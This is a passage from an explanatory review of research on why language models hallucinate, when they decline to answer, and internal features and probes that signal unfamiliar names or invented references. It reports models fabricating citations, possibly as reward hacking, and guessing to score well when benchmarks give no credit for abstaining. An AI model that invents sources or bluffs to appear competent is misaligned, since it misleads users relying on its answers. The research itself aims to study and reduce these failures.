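| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.6% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.4% | 43.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 35.4% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved every two-colour version of the colouring problems and 52.4% of the three-colour versions. The researchers' own programs solved every test case, so computational limits did not force these errors. The gap shows that models are worse at writing correct programs for NP-complete problems.

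The failures support this reading. On the NP-complete problems, the most common type was a program that crashed, at 44.1%, and nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or incomplete code. Rewriting the problems also lowered accuracy in both classes, by 29.6 percentage points for the problems in P and 19.5 for the NP-complete problems.

### Does more time or longer reasoning help?

When Sayeedi and colleagues gave the programs ten times as long to run, accuracy on the NP-complete problems rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%. They conclude that time was not the main problem. But if a program's running time doubles with each additional item, ten times as much time lets it handle only about three more items.

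The same arithmetic limits reasoning in text. A model that checked one combination per token would need 32,768 tokens to check every combination of 15 yes-or-no choices, and ten times as many tokens would cover only 18 choices. Better methods rule out many combinations at once, but all known methods for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) hypothesizes that the length of a model's reasoning should grow in proportion to a question's complexity, while accuracy falls exponentially. Accuracy would fall this way if each step had a fixed chance of going wrong. With a 1% chance per step, a chain of 100 steps is right 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps is almost never right.

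Some models handle long problems much better than others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared 12 leading models on 200 logic problems of different sizes. Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect even on the larger problems, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 declined slowly. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest ones. These figures are a conditional measure of accuracy, not simply the share of problems solved. They suggest that many failures on long problems are due to the limits of particular models, since a newer model can still solve problems of the same size.

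### Do models decline to answer?

These tests don't show whether models would admit that a problem is too hard, because their scoring doesn't reward it. The test by Sayeedi and colleagues counts a reply of IDK as a failure, just like a program that fails a test case. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for IDK and one may give partial credit. They prove that when a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, declining is never the best choice, since even a random guess at a 128-bit message has a higher expected score than IDK.

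"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions state a confidence threshold t and that wrong answers lose t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and IDK would clearly be the best response to a decryption request.

Without such a penalty, models may look competent by guessing. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested models on whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical conditions. Models could score deceptively well by answering "yes" too often, so the researchers also required them to give an assignment that satisfies the conditions, which is easy to check. One model, Phi4-reasoning-plus, often ran out of space and gave no usable answer even on problems of moderate size, which is different from declining to answer.

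A model could run the same check before it answers. If its assignment fails, it can keep looking or say that it hasn't found one, so it would never present a wrong assignment as a solution. Nobody knows a short check that can confirm, in every case, that no assignment exists. The person without the key can't check a decryption at all.

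## Can a model tell what it may derive from what it must have seen?

Kalai and Vempala end their 2024 paper with a question about the difference between an inequality nobody has written down before, such as 17 < 124398, and the title of a book that doesn't exist. People know that they can write a new inequality if it is correct, but that they can't make up a book title. Kalai and Vempala presume that this is how people avoid hallucinating. They think a language model might be able to represent the same difference, possibly even with 2024 technology.

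They raise this as a possible step in turning a base model into one that states facts reliably. Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions. The model has memorised the answers to 400 of them, another 300 are new sums, and the last 300 ask for birthdays that the training data omit. If the model never makes a mistake in addition, three policies have these results:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
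| Answer everything | 701 | 299 | 0 |
| Answer only from memory | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| Answer from memory or by a rule | 700 | 0 | 300 |

The 701 in the first row includes one lucky guess at a birthday. To follow the policy in the last row, a model needs to detect whether it has stored an answer and, if it hasn't, whether it can work one out.

### Features for known and unknown names

Some models detect whether they have stored anything about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

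They then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers scored each feature by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and picked the highest, which would exclude a feature that worked only for films.

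The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

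Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model but tested their effect on the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model invented facts about a fictitious player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

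The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the normal activity in the relevant layers, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Random features served as a comparison.

Some attention heads copy facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer. Part of the explanation is that these heads paid less attention to unknown names. Increasing the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to names the model knew.

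Since the features come from the base model, pretraining seems to produce a signal that a name is unfamiliar before anyone trains the model to decline. The hallucination bounds still hold, because they apply to a calibrated base model whether or not it has this signal. Kalai and Vempala likewise argue that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

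### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked the question in a chat format, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

Their analysis suggests that the assistant declines by default. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the same features for Jordan, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

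Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline. The model declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project.

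The model probably recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall any of his papers. The features respond to the name, while the question is about something more specific. The definition Ferrando and colleagues use has the same weakness, because a model that gets two facts about a player right may not have stored a third.

### Checking references by asking again

Early research on invented references used only the models' outputs. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models produce 1,000 titles each on computer science topics. They counted a title as real if a web search found an exact match. They then asked each model about its own titles, either directly, by asking whether the paper existed, or indirectly, by asking who wrote it in three separate sessions. If the model names different authors each time, it has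 probably made up the title.

The researchers report each result as an AUC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen invented title as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For GPT-4, the question about authors scored 0.878 and the best direct question scored 0.887. The tests were not effective for the weakest models.

The errors resemble the Karpathy case. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". The test can also fail in the other direction, when a title is real but the model can't recall its authors.

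Agrawal and colleagues, including Kalai, conclude that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, since the same model can often detect its own inventions afterwards. The 2024 paper cites this work as a reason to think a model might be able to separate titles from inequalities.

### Detecting invented references from inside the model

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The probes were trained to detect errors in each part of a reference: title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). They worked well on the part they were trained on, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92, but scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other parts, which is close to chance.

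This need not contradict Ferrando and colleagues, whose features worked for players, films, cities and songs alike. They searched for general features, whereas Chen and colleagues trained each probe on one part of a reference, so the training did not favour a signal that the parts might share. The probes also read the model's activity while it processed a finished reference, so the results show that this activity separates real from invented references, but not that the signal was available before the model wrote them.

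For each part of a reference, Chen and colleagues also identified between 30 and 224 neurons, out of about 1.8 million, whose activity predicted errors. They switched these neurons off or quadrupled their activity, then had the model generate new references. The table gives the percentage of references in which the relevant part was correct.

| Part | Unmodified model | Neurons off | Neurons at four times their activity | Random neurons off |
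|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Switching the neurons off helped with titles and authors but not with years or venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain for titles was six or seven references. Amplifying the neurons had much larger effects, but the study had no control in which random neurons were amplified, and a strong disturbance might harm the output whichever neurons it affects.

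A model with a reliable internal signal might still fabricate. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave the same 900 questions to 12 open models with different prompts. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Among post-trained models, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation was 34% with a neutral prompt, 45% with a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, and 74% with a prompt that asked for citations.

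Each model's weights were the same under every prompt, so differences in stored knowledge can't explain the increase. Naboulsi suggests that post-training may reward answers that look well sourced, but notes that the models may just be following instructions. Three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, while a fourth, added later, fabricated more.

### Why unfamiliarity is not enough

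All of these signals concern whether the model has stored something, and a new sum is as unfamiliar to it as an invented title. In the earlier example of a hundred million sums, a learner that declined every unfamiliar question would decline 99.99% of the sums it could answer.

A whole statement's probability doesn't separate the two cases either. There are about 500 billion true inequalities of the form a < b between whole numbers below one million. If a model produced all of them equally often, each would have a probability of about two in a trillion, and an invented title could easily be more probable than that.

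The writer of an inequality can choose any two numbers. The numbers then determine the sign, and a model that has learned to compare numbers gives the right sign a probability close to 1. Such a model can therefore make up the numbers with little risk of error, but it can't safely make up the words in a title, because no rule determines them.

This suggests that a model could decide when to answer without representing the distinction. A well-trained base model spreads its probability over 365 dates for an unseen birthday, while a model that has learned to add puts nearly all its probability on one number for a new sum. A model that declined whenever no answer was likely would decline the birthday and answer the sum. The consistency test of Agrawal and colleagues doesn't require the model to represent the distinction either, since three separate attempts at a sum would agree if the model can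 add.

The rule fails when a model is confident for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues' models confidently inferred attributes from surnames, and GPT-4 confidently attributed an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman. A model may recognise that it can calculate an answer and still get it wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it counted the Ds in its own name. Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable.

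A model also cannot always establish that a subject has no rule. Birthdays generated with a secret key, for example, follow a rule that no efficient learner could find from the data. A learner can only tell that it has found no rule that predicts unseen cases. That is enough to decide whether to answer, because the learner should decline whether no rule exists or it has failed to find one.

The validity classification error used by Kalai and colleagues could measure how well a model can judge statements it hasn't seen in each subject. The error is low for spelling and high for unseen birthdays. Developers could estimate it by withholding some true statements from training and testing whether the model can tell them from false ones. This would show where the model can safely go beyond its training data, but the model wouldn't necessarily use that information when it answers.

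### Hard calculations

A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a possible link between calculation and declining to answer. The researchers instructed Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model answered that it didn't know and that the problem was for grown-ups. Without the instruction, or in the role of a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

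Features related to the preschool role and a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" both contributed to the "I don't know" response. The latter was also active when the model answered as a graduate student, so it doesn't cause a refusal by itself. It was not active for the square root of 25, which the preschool character answered. Activating it for that question made the character more likely to decline.

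So the difficulty of a calculation may affect the same "unknown answer" pathway as missing knowledge. But both square roots follow from a rule, so the feature separates easy problems from hard ones, not systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The evidence is also preliminary, since this note is based mainly on a single prompt and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like early results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

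### How to test the distinction itself

None of these studies tests whether a model represents the difference between an inequality and a book title. The studies of names and references use only subjects in which an unfamiliar answer is almost always wrong, so they can't show whether a feature that is active on "Turquoise Submarine" responds to unfamiliarity in general or only to unfamiliar things that no rule can supply. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the awareness they found may be specific to the way models recall facts.

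Models have internal differences that could help them separate facts they must have seen from those they can derive. Ruis and colleagues found that factual answers and worked calculations depend on different kinds of document, and Merullo and colleagues found that removing memorised text harms some abilities much more than others. But these differences don't mean that a model uses them to decide whether to answer.

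A good test would train one model on two made-up operations that use the same symbols, one following a rule and the other filled in at random, and withhold part of each table. The withheld entries would all be equally unfamiliar, but only those from the rule-based table could be worked out. If the model learned the rule, researchers could look for a feature that is active on withheld entries from the random table but not on those from the rule-based table. Comparing new sums with invented titles would be a poor test, because a feature could separate them just by responding to digits.

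They could then switch the feature off. If it represents the distinction, a model trained to decline questions it can't answer should begin to guess at the random entries, while its answers for the other table stay the same. The test would also have to work for new pairs of operations, because otherwise the feature might only identify which of the two tables a question came from.
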